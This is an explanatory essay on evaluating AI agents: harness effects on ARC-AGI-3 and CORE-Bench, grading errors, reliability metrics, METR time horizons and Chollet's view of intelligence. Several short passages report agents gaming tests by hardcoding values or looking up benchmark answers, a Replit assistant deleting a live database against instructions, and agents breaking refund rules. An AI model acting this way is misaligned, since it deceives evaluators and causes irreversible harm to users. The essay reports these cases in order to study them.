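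A model in the Standard harness also takes a harder test than the people it is compared with. The foundation's policy is to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information. But the human players kept their memories between moves, while the model keeps only its notes and its recent moves. A person who forgot each plan as soon as she had acted on it would presumably do much worse too.

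In the Standard harness's defence, it lets models write notes, and good notes can help a lot. Astra developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the remaining steps. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With notes like these, Astra reached 62.7%. Good note-taking is a real and useful ability, but the prompt in the foundation's paper tells models only that their replies will carry over to the next turn, not that their private reasoning will disappear. With that warning, models might have taken fuller notes.

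The Standard harness is a poor test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a model can fail for lack of memory, but it is a reasonable test of whether the model still learns in less convenient surroundings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points lower in the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. It was capable of mastering almost all the games, but its performance was not robust to losing memory features it normally has.

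### Code tools and the comparison with people

By default, neither of the foundation's harnesses lets a model write and run programs, but other developers have added this ability. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness in which Claude Opus 5 could search a log of the game, edit files and run scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and finished every level, whereas its official score is 30.16%. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the number of games matches the public set and the official score comes from private games. Strands Agents makes the harness, so it has an interest in promoting it.

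Code helps so much partly because the benchmark counts only moves in the game as actions, not tool calls or reasoning. A person in a maze has to explore it by moving or search it in her head, and every wrong turn counts against her. A model with a code interpreter can write a small simulation of the maze, try thousands of routes in it and then take the best one in the game. Astra did something close to this in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets models run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move.

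The people in the foundation's tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This doesn't make the results invalid, since an office worker can use a computer, and an employer who wants a game solved may not care whether the model or its program found the route. But the results can't show that a model learns as efficiently as a person, because the people didn't have the same tools. A fair comparison would either give human players a computer and time to use it or stop the model from using code.

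Astra's results with the Provider Adapter largely avoid this objection. At maximum effort and without code tools from the foundation, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even after learning to win. It accepts that Astra disproved this but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

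This test still differs from the human test in two ways. The formula doesn't count how much reasoning a model does before each move, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could run tools behind its own interface, where outside testers can't see them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

### Faulty harnesses and faulty answer keys

ARC-AGI-3 has no written answer key, since each game detects when the player has won. Most benchmarks have one, and it may contain mistakes. CORE-Bench shows how errors in the key and a harness poorly suited to the model can combine to distort a single score.

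In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce particular results. In the hard version, the agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested models in CORE-Agent, a harness made for this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and got a far better result. The team checked his work and published its findings in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

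| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. The older model scored higher in CORE-Agent, and the newer one scored higher in Claude Code. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each result. Its percentages imply 45 tasks, so the 9-point loss amounts to four tasks and could be due to chance. The 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks, which is almost certainly too many to be due to chance.

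The Princeton team did not find out why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Another possibility was that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. Either explanation undermines the idea that evaluators can measure any model's ability with one standard harness. The team had built its leaderboard on the assumption that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, which it now doubted.

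Grading errors accounted for much of what was left. To allow for rounding and random variation, the team had run each paper's code three times and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so an agent's answer could fail because of a tiny difference in how a computer stored a decimal. Other questions were ambiguous, and the scorer rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team found eight affected tasks and marked Opus 4.5's answers to them as correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The score rose from 78% to 95%, with two tasks still unsolved.

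Most of the model's failures came from the harness or the grading, so the original 42% understated how much of the work it could do. The corrected score is probably a little too high, because the team describes checking rejected answers by hand but not accepted ones. Any wrong answer the scorer accepted would still count as a success.

The team checked the tasks by hand when it built the benchmark but still missed these errors. At the time, the best agents scored about 20%, so nearly every failure was genuine and the faulty tasks had little effect on scores. Once a system can do almost every task, faults in the test cause a large share of its remaining failures, so the last few points below 100% are the least trustworthy part of its score.

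CORE-Bench is not unusual. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, after an audit of part of the benchmark found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems examined. Errors can also raise scores. The Princeton team mentions that τ-bench, a test of customer service, used to count some empty responses as successes. According to Buntz, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2026 that a program could satisfy the scoring checks of eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

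A poor harness can also limit a model's performance outside software. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an experiment by Robocurve in which one of OpenAI's Astra models had to use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then gave the model tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, without changing the model or the number of times the harness could call it. The model succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time.

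### What the logs contain

Most of these problems can't be seen in the final score, but they can often be seen in the log of a run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team collected logs from 21,730 runs and searched 1,634 of them with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified kinds of behaviour. These logs came from CORE-Bench, from AssistantBench, in which agents must find information on the web, and from SciCode, in which they must program scientific calculations. The researchers checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand.

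In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents may also meet obstacles in tasks they complete, or get past one and then fail for another reason. But an evaluator who ignores the logs will count all of these failures as failures of the model.

Some failures came from contradictory instructions. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark the task as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the scorer marked the explanation wrong. AssistantBench also prohibits guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was not sure enough.

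Other failures do reflect on the model. In AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Agents that checked their results also did better, although tasks that are easier to check may also be easier to complete.

The team compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a failed system only needed more reasoning.

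The logs also give reason to doubt some successes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. The team also found that one harness for τ-bench included real test questions among the examples it showed the model, and had to discard runs it had already paid for.

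### How to read a failure

These cases suggest an order in which to investigate a failed test, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Read the trace, the step-by-step record of what the model saw, wrote and did. Find where the run first went wrong, and look for missing information or broken tools before that point.
2. Check the answer key and the scorer. Someone who knows the subject should solve the task without looking at the key and then judge the model's answer.
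3. Change one component at a time, such as the harness, a tool or the budget, and keep everything else the same. If two things change together, nobody can tell which one mattered.
4. Rerun each setup several times. A system that succeeds half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.
5. Compare the result with people who had the same information, tools, memory and time.

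GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, is a useful example because the foundation published a detailed explanation of why it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC Prize Foundation began by using AI programming agents to go through 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games, then checked the findings by hand. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described objects as moving in mirror image, but then listed Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as possibilities for the game it was playing. ARC Prize concluded that the model could describe the correct rule but had trouble committing to it. Opus 4.7 instead committed quickly to theories that were often wrong. It once won a first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what a click did, then failed the next level because of the same mistake.

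The official test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the foundation analysed a separate run in a mode designed to make the model describe its thinking more explicitly. The reasoning traces from that run may not represent the runs that produced the 0.43% score.

Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the failure. Each game detects a win automatically, and the foundation included a game only after at least two people had solved it.

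The investigation stops at the third step. The foundation published its diagnosis before OpenAI reported that the harness was discarding private reasoning. A model that loses its plans after each move has to interpret the game again, which could look very much like an inability to commit to a theory. OpenAI published no result for GPT-5.5 with its reasoning retained. The contrast with Opus 4.7 doesn't resolve this, because the two models may not have had equal access to their own past reasoning. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

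Repeated runs would probably change little, since a score this low across dozens of games is not just bad luck. Comparing the model with people would need more care, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games by the same formula, far above GPT-5.5's score.

The evidence supports the conclusion that GPT-5.5 could not learn these games in the official harness, but it does not establish the foundation's more interesting claim, that the model was unable to form and keep a theory. Rerunning GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games, with retained reasoning as the only change, would do much to settle the question.

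## How does robustness differ from capability, and how is it measured?

Rerunning a test, as someone could do with GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, also shows which tasks an agent can do at all and which it does every time. A single score mixes the two together, so researchers use two measures to separate them. pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries, which is close to capability. pass^k is the share that it solves in all k tries, which also requires consistency. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) traces pass^k to the customer service test τ-bench.

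### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents average 80% on the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each try at every task. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding on all k is p^k. Averaged over the 100 tasks, both measures stay at 80% for Agent A as k grows, while for Agent B the first rises toward 100% and the second falls toward 0%.

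| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The probability that Agent B fails a given task five times in a row is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000, so it solves nearly every task at least once in five attempts. The probability that it succeeds all five times is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Which agent is more useful depends on whether wrong answers are caught before they take effect. A programmer whose tests catch every faulty program would prefer Agent B, because she can run it until the tests pass. An airline whose agent issues refunds without review would prefer Agent A, provided the airline knows which 20 kinds of request not to give it.

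The last row of the table shows outcome consistency, a measure from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. It is the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that an agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that failed all 100 tasks every time would also score 1, so a high score is good only if the average success rate is also high.

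Evaluators have to estimate p from a handful of successes and failures. In five runs of each task, Agent B would by luck solve about a third of the tasks every time, and those tasks would look perfectly consistent. Its measured consistency would average 0.49, not 0.36. Published figures based on a few runs per task therefore probably overstate most agents' consistency slightly. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency because it gave a task 0 unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. Four readers reported the error, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now uses the corrected version.

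Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, propose counting the tasks on which a system has, say, at least a 95% chance of success. They start with a range of possible success rates for each task and narrow it after each run. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, five successes in five runs give only a 26% probability that the true rate is above 95%. It takes 58 successes in a row to raise that probability to 95%. Running each of the 165 public GAIA questions 58 times would take 9,570 runs.

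To save runs, Kher and colleagues picked the next task after each run, choosing the one where another run should reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, one of them a sample of 27 GAIA questions, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across tasks. Few evaluators put in this much effort, so claims about consistency usually rest on three to five runs.

### Changing a task without changing its meaning

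Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing something that should not matter and dividing an agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before. An agent that scores 60% on the original tasks and 45% on the altered ones has a robustness of 0.75. They cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit if the change helps. Repeated runs don't test robustness, because nothing changes between them.

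They made three kinds of change:

- Rewording. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task in five ways that imitate hurried typing. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- Format. In τ-bench, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- Faults. One in five calls to a tool ran into a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.

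The ratio compares two averages, so it can hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solved 50 tasks in their original wording and a different 50 after rewording would have a perfect score. The ratio also can't separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary variation between runs, which matters for an agent that is inconsistent even when the wording stays the same.

The study measures four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the rating with the result. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues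 leave out safety because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tests them on the 165 public GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after removing 24 faulty ones. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

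The paper describes five runs per task, but the team's published τ-bench scores fit three runs per task. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%.

### How consistent are current agents?

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), show most of the pattern. The GAIA figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the others come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

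| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

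GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency was practically the same. GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.60 means that at least 40% of the questions gave mixed results, with the agent right on some runs and wrong on others. It can therefore have been right on every run for fewer than half of the questions, although its accuracy averaged 62.8%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was much steadier, with mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, only one fewer than GPT-5.2.

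Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. One agent that scored 0.84 got 79.2% of the questions right. Another was Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, which got 12.9% right and was consistent mainly because it failed the same questions every time.

The lowest possible outcome consistency depends on an agent's accuracy. This is a weakness in the measure, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy. An agent that averages 12.9% can't score below about 0.55, because most of its results must be failures, while an agent that averages 50% can score as low as 0. Comparisons are fair only between agents whose accuracies are about equally far from 50%, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA.

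Language models usually pick each token partly at random. The researchers set this randomness to zero wherever a company allowed it, but some variation between runs remains. The rounding of numbers can depend on how busy the company's servers are, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. On GAIA, the live web adds more variation, since a search may return different pages an hour later. In the logs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. An early difference can then lead to a different page and a different answer.

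The harness affects consistency scores too. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA harness, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to copies of the test online. A missing software component had also made agents fail every question that came with an Excel file. These faults would raise the consistency score without making an agent more dependable, because it would get the same result each time, whether by looking up the answer or by failing to open the file. The team has fixed these faults.

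### Rewording does more damage than faults

On GAIA, robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability score had a ratio of only 0.77, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the questions were reworded to look hastily typed. On τ-bench, most of the newer models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service agent has few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas an agent searching the whole web can take a different course.

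Some of this loss may come from the rewordings themselves. One of the paper's examples turns the Eiffel Tower question into a request for the population of Paris, which does two steps of the reasoning for the agent. If GPT-4o could make a question easier by accident, it could also drop a detail that the answer depends on. The protocol removes stray formatting and very short outputs, but neither filter would catch a change of meaning. Someone would have to read the rewordings of the failed questions to find out how much of the drop was due to the agents.

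Format changes did much less harm, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.00 on GAIA. With injected faults, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost more than a third.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with phrasing. However, the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so if the code ran as printed, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a one in three chance of seeing any fault. The high ratios show that agents cope with occasional errors, but not how they behave when a service stays down.

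Gupta's benchmark addresses part of this problem by testing several levels of perturbation and infrastructure failure and by repeating runs. The method borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a working system to see whether the rest keeps running. Raising the level shows where an agent starts to fail, which testing at a single level can't do.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

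An agent that is wrong in one case out of ten is much easier to use if it can flag the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues measure two aspects of this ability. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An agent that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones scores 0.5.

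An agent can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to check.

Recent models are generally much less overconfident than early ones. On τ-bench, calibration rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination also rose between these two models on τ-bench, from 0.57 to 0.72, but it fell on GAIA, from 0.80 to 0.76. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. About one in five of its answers was wrong, and its confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing those answers from the correct ones.

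Agents now break the rules much less often. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a compliance rate of 36%, so the agent broke at least one rule in nearly two thirds of its runs. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common breach across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's breaches had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. A language model made these judgments, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability is uncertain.

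### Has reliability improved?

The study's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's account of an earlier version with 14 models, says much the same. Princeton adds that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA.

That last claim fits the consistency scores but not the overall score, which rose from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79 for GPT-5.5. The team also tested GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort and may have been referring to that version.

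The apparent size of the gains also depends on the scale. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku had an overall reliability of 0.69 despite answering only one question in eight correctly, because it failed consistently and kept most of its few successes after the changes. With such a weak agent already at 0.69, later agents had little room to improve. The best agent reached 0.85, which halves the distance to a perfect score. Over the same range of models, the error rate fell by about three quarters, from 87% to 21%. Reliability therefore improved more slowly than accuracy, but calling its gains "small" slightly understates them.

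The average also hides the differences that matter most to a user. Calibration and rule-following improved a lot, fault tolerance was high almost throughout, and consistency on GAIA barely changed. Three agents on GAIA have the same overall score of 0.82, although their accuracies are 25.7%, 54.7% and 76.2%.

These figures come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points, and there is no reason to think that consistency is less sensitive. The researchers also ran OpenAI's models through the older of the company's two programming interfaces. If that interface dropped the models' earlier reasoning between steps, as ARC Prize's harness did, GPT-5.5's results on GAIA might understate how consistent the model is in OpenAI's own products. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the study with Codex and Claude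 Code, which would help to show whether they do.

### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

One could object that reliability doesn't need separate measures, because an agent that solves every task is also consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. On this view, developers should keep improving accuracy and let reliability follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but reply that it holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Researchers also write harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agents A and B do.

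The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply implies. An agent with 90% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy must have at least 0.96. Consistency therefore stops being a separate problem well before an agent is perfect, at least on the tasks in the test.

Accuracy on a benchmark's original wording sets no lower limit on accuracy after rewording. In principle, an agent could score 100% on the benchmark and fail half of the same tasks when they are reworded. Even if a truly capable agent would solve the tasks in any wording, as a defender of the objection could argue, evaluators would still have to change the wording to find out whether an agent was capable, and the objection was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

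High accuracy doesn't limit how much damage each remaining error can do. An agent that fails only 1% of the time could still delete a user's files when it fails.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

GAIA's harder levels have more steps, but the test doesn't measure how performance changes as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a method for measuring this. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

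1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes on each.
2. It runs the model on the tasks and records which attempts succeed.
3. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from eight to sixteen.
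4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. A manager who would accept failure on half of tasks could give the model tasks that would take a person two working days, but one who would accept failure on only one in five would have to limit them to about three hours.

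Most employers want better than 80%, and the curve can be extended to any success rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve gives

odds of success on a task of length t = (h ÷ t)^b

where b sets how steep the curve is. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. With h at 16 hours, or 960 minutes, moving from 50% to 80% means shortening the task from 960 minutes to 186, which is a factor of about 5.2. Each time the odds are multiplied by 4, then, the task must become 5.2 times shorter. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 99 is 4 multiplied by itself about 3.3 times. The task must therefore be 5.2^3.3, or about 230, times shorter than 16 hours. That makes the 99% horizon about 4 minutes.

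This figure is not reliable enough to quote as a finding, because the 16-hour estimate of the 50% horizon is only a lower bound. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and the same calculation would give a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds. The formula would make the model look worse at short tasks because it was better at long ones.

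There are also too few data to measure success rates near 100% precisely. In 100 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail once on average and a model with 97% three times, a difference chance can easily produce. Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem. If 2% of the short tasks had a broken scorer that rejected correct work, no model could score above 98% on them, and the 99% horizon would not exist. METR's results are informative about the middle of the curve, where models both succeed and fail often, but the curve's shape near 100% is mostly an assumption.

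Even the 80% horizon is easy to misread, because it averages over tasks as a benchmark score does. Claude Mythos Preview might complete each three-hour task four times out of five, like Agent B, or it might complete four fifths of the tasks every time and the rest never, like Agent A. The gap between the two horizons shows that success falls as tasks get longer, but not how much of that fall is due to inconsistency.

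### How errors add up over a long task

As with GAIA's multi-step questions, the simplest explanation for the fall in success is that longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right with probability s and never repairs a mistake completes a task of n steps with probability s^n. If it is right 99% of the time, it can go 69 steps before its chance of success drops to 50%, and if it is right 99.9% of the time, it can go 693. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

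By the same formula, an agent that must be more reliable is limited to much shorter tasks. The agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing one of 22. If it must succeed 99% of the time, it is limited to tasks of one step.

If every minute of work carried the same risk, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is only about 3 hours, and the mismatch would be larger if its 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours. The assumption of constant risk therefore doesn't describe this model well. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some three-hour tasks may need a skill the model lacks, and it would fail those however carefully it took each step.

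The formula also assumes that agents never correct their mistakes. In practice, they often notice an error message or a failed test and try again. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but fixes some of those mistakes, only the unfixed ones count as failures.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
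| 98% | 98% | 90% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. If it recovers from enough of them, it can still complete a 100-step task, although the repairs take extra time and money. This fits the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which agents that corrected their mistakes succeeded more often. To predict success on a long task, an evaluator therefore needs to know both the agent's error rate on single steps and how often it recovers.

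An agent can recover from an error only if it notices that something is wrong. A crashed program is hard to miss, but copying a plausible number from the wrong web page produces no error message. The low discrimination scores on GAIA suggest that agents often miss this second kind of error, although the agents reported their confidence only at the end of each task and might notice more while working.

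Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, in which case success falls faster than the formula predicts. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and invented facts in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. Some mistakes can't be repaired. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If an agent makes an irreversible error on one step in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one, however good it is at fixing other errors.

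## Do wins on narrow tests indicate general intelligence?

Consistency scores and time horizons describe how a system performs on the kinds of tasks tested. People often draw a much wider conclusion from a high score, reasoning that someone who does well on a hard exam is usually good at many other things, so a machine that does well on it should be too.

There is good evidence that people who do well on narrow tests have higher general intelligence. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.5, if scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two people does better on one test also does better on another about two times in three. Psychologists call the general factor in such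 scores *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that *g* also predicts how people do in education and at work.

This explains why a bar exam result is some evidence of how good a candidate is at maths, but not why an examiner can assume that the candidate can read a clock. Nearly every adult can do that, including those who fail the exam.

We therefore need two assumptions to apply the inference to machines. The first is that a model that outperforms others on one test tends to outperform them on other tests, which researchers can check. The second is that a model that passes a hard test also has the ordinary skills of the people who pass it. GPT-4's results on GAIA and recent models' poor clock reading show that we can't take the second assumption for granted.

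How the test taker got the score also matters. A law student has a few years to prepare and can't memorise an answer to every possible question, so she has to learn principles that apply to new cases. A developer can train a model on far more text than any student could read.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a system's skill at a task depends on the knowledge built into it (its priors), its experience, and how well it turns these into skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later co-founded, explains that with unlimited priors or training data, developers can make a system skilled even if it generalises poorly. Chollet concluded that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

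A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, and a system gets credit for a task only if it reaches the required skill level. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's experience prepared it for.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game. The difficulty is 10 units for both, and both start with 5 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 5 units of practice and the other needs 95. If we divide difficulty by the sum of knowledge and practice, the first scores 10 ÷ 10 = 1 and the second scores 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, even though they end up playing equally well.

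Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real model. The full definition measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can find that length. Outsiders also don't know everything in a commercial model's training data. A benchmark can only approximate the definition, using tasks that need little prior knowledge and that developers haven't prepared the system for.

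Chollet's definition of intelligence is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. A surgeon who needed ten years to master an operation may be the best person to perform it, and a patient has little reason to care how fast she learned. The definition is useful for judging whether a system can cope with something new, but less useful for judging whether it can do a familiar job, where skill gained from extensive training or built-in knowledge may be enough.

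### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

With his paper, Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that all red squares fall to the bottom. Chollet tried to design puzzles that require only knowledge close to what people are born with, so that wide reading would help little.

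Systems that used very large amounts of computation eventually beat the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-2 harder to beat in this way, while keeping it easy for people. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. Because this is an old competition result, it is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply between March and September 2026.

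A defender of language models could take this history as evidence that the models have become better at learning. A critic could reply that developers have only made them good at one more kind of test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related objection, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

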